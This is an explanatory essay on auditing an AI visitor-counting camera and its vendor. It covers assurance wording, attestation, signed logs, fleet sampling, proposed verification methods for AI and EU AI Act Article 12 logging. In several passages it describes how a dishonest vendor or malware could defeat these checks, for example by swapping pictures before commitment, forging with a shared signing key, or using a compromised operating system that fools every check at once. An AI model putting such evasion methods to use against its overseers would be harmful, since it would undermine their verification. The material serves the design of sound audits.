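> The auditor gives reasonable assurance on the count and limited assurance on software and privacy. In the auditor's opinion, the reported total of 14,400 visitors agrees, in all material respects, with the result of running classifier M on the pictures that the camera recorded. The auditor compared 30 startup measurements with values published by the vendor, and nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the camera ran other software. The measurements do not cover changes between restarts. The auditor also recorded the camera's traffic through the shop's router on seven days, and nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the camera sent pictures on those days. The vendor states that the camera has no other connection, but the auditor did not test this claim. The auditor gives no conclusion on whether the pictures show everyone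 who came in, or on how accurately M classifies them.

The 95% figure belongs in the description of the sample, not in the opinion. It accounts only for chance in selecting the sample, and the IAASB notes that the overall level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number. The full report would also describe the four procedures and explain that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. It should rely only on log fields that the signature covers.

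The last sentence of the opinion leaves out M's accuracy, which the landlord probably cares about. The auditor could estimate it with little extra work by looking at the sampled pictures while rerunning M.

If one rerun had given a different class, the auditor would have had to find out why before writing anything. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis likewise recommend investigating any mismatch when an NPU's output should match its reference exactly.

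### The same month with the vendor under suspicion

Now suppose the landlord suspects the vendor of lowering the counts to please its customers, the shopkeepers. The auditor has the same evidence as before, but most of it supports only weaker conclusions.

The vendor installed the signing key, so it could have signed anything. The checkpoints still prevent it from changing a record after the evening it sent the checkpoint. The startup measurements match values the vendor chose, so they show only that the camera started with the vendor's software. The reruns are still sound if the auditor used an inspected copy of M. But the vendor's software selected which pictures to commit to, and it could have replaced every tenth visitor with an empty doorway first. The capture came from the auditor's equipment, so it is valid for those seven days and that one connection.

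The opinion becomes:

> The auditor could not obtain sufficient evidence about how many people entered the shop or which software the camera ran, and gives no conclusion on either. Each evening the vendor's software committed to a set of pictures. In a random sample of 4,800 of them, classifier M gave the recorded class every time, but the auditor has no independent evidence that these pictures came from the lens. On seven unannounced days, the camera sent 60 KB through the shop's router. The auditor cannot exclude uploads on other days or through another connection. The auditor does not rely on the startup measurements or on the vendor's statement that the camera has no other connection.

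The first paragraph is a disclaimer of conclusion, which the IAASB allows when the auditor can't get enough evidence and the possible effects are too widespread for an "except for" qualification. An auditor who already expects the client's restrictions to lead to a disclaimer must not accept the job as an assurance engagement. The auditor could instead agree on procedures with the client and report the factual results without an opinion.

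Before disclaiming a conclusion on the count, the auditor should look for other evidence, as the standard requires when they doubt the evidence they have. They could compute the startup reference values from inspected source code and install a new signing key. The simplest and most useful addition is a person who counts visitors at the door during randomly chosen hours. If the vendor's records agreed with enough of these counts, the auditor could replace the disclaimer with limited assurance on the count.

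### Checks that fail together

Three favourable results are much stronger evidence than one only if an attacker would have to defeat each check separately. Suppose each of three checks misses a tampered camera 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss it in 0.1% of cases. But if half of each check's misses come from a compromised operating system that defeats all three at once, they all miss it in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change this figure.

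A shared key is the easiest weakness to spot. If one key signs the picture records, the hourly totals and the checkpoints, a thief who copies it can forge them all. The damage is greater if every camera holds the same key. Oesch and colleagues recommend separate credentials for each device, and warn that installing different models on different devices can't make up for a shared key or a common firmware bug. They also cite the camera company Verkada, which neglected basic measures such as unique passwords. In 2021 hackers accessed 150,000 of its customers' live cameras.

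A shared operating system is harder to notice because the evidence takes such different forms. In an ordinary camera or phone, the same operating system supplies or enforces the signed log, the accelerator report, the missing internet permission and the processor counter, so malware that controls it can falsify all four. In the November audit, the log and the reruns share this weakness because both depend on pictures that the operating system delivers.

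A shared supplier is the most common problem. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the party that vouches for a device's ability to produce evidence from the party that supplies the reference values, but note that manufacturers typically play both roles. The same company may also install the keys in its factory, and an attacker who compromises that process can forge evidence for every device. If the camera's vendor also runs the verifier, all the evidence the landlord receives depends on trusting that one company.

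The auditor can test for these overlaps by asking what a single attacker would need to control to make all the results favourable. For the November count, the attacker would need to control only the vendor's software. With a person counting at the door, the attacker would also have to bribe or deceive that person. The router capture is independent too, but it concerns privacy and adds no confidence in the count.

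### From one camera to a fleet

The vendor may have thousands of cameras, and the auditor can examine only some of them. The calculation for sampled pictures also works for cameras. If 5% of the fleet are altered, 59 randomly chosen cameras are all unaltered with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

An auditor who examines 59 random cameras and finds none altered can write, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the fleet are altered. If the fleet has only 100 cameras, examining 45 is enough. If one of the 59 is altered, the limit rises to about 8%, and returning it to 5% would take a sample of 93 cameras with only one altered.

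This calculation assumes that the examination finds every alteration. If it finds only half of them, 59 clean results support a limit of 10%, and the auditor needs 119 cameras for a limit of 5%. If malware can hide from the examination completely, as it can when the examination relies on a hash reported by the camera's own software, the auditor learns nothing however many cameras they examine.

A valid finding that fewer than 5% of a fleet's 10,000 cameras are altered still allows for 499 altered ones. If a dishonest vendor altered only the three cameras in the shops with the highest rents, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them less than 2% of the time. The auditor should examine the cameras in such shops as well as the random sample.

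If an official update lowers every camera's count, checking a single camera is enough to detect it, as long as the auditor compares that camera's software with inspected code. If they instead compare it with the hash that the vendor published for the update, all 10,000 cameras will pass.

The auditor must choose the cameras, and the vendor shouldn't learn which ones in advance. If a shopkeeper refuses to let the auditor in, the auditor should count that camera as a failure or list it separately in the report. Replacing it with a camera from a more cooperative shop would bias the sample towards people with nothing to hide.

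### What regulators ask for

*Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari's September 2026 assessment of 20 ways to govern AI while it runs, includes seven verification methods. Three of them resemble the evidence an auditor might want from a camera:

| Method | Rating | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference inside an enclave | Near-term | 2 to 3 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires research and development | 5 to 10 years |
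| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research and development | 5 to 10 years |

Ansari rates the other four methods as currently deployable: signatures on AI agents' calls to other software, reports of capability tests, logs of retrieved sources, and access to a model's written reasoning. None of them would show which classifier a camera ran, and "currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. When the company running the AI is the adversary, only 11 of the 60 ratings across all 20 methods are "adequate", and none is if the company has the resources of a state.

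The ratings are based on the documentation of four cloud services, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so they don't transfer directly to small devices. The estimate of five to ten years seems too pessimistic for zero-knowledge proofs of a small classifier, since Bionetta can already produce them on a phone. Enclaves in cheap cameras would need different chips, so they seem likely to take longer than the estimated two to three years. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed with Ansari on five.

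The European Union's AI Act requires less than any of these methods provide. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The duty begins on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or attestation, so an unsigned log that the vendor could edit might satisfy its wording.

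A camera that only counts visitors is probably not a high-risk system, though one that identifies people by their faces could be. For remote biometric identification, the article requires the log to contain at least certain items, including the input data that led to a match, so a vendor of such a camera could not promise to keep no pictures.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) also considers ordinary logs inadequate, but for a different reason. It observes that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, and argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight between people and AI systems, which such logs don't capture. Recording those interactions would not make the log harder to forge, so a landlord who wants signed checkpoints, startup quotes or access for reruns has to require them in the lease or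 the vendor contract.
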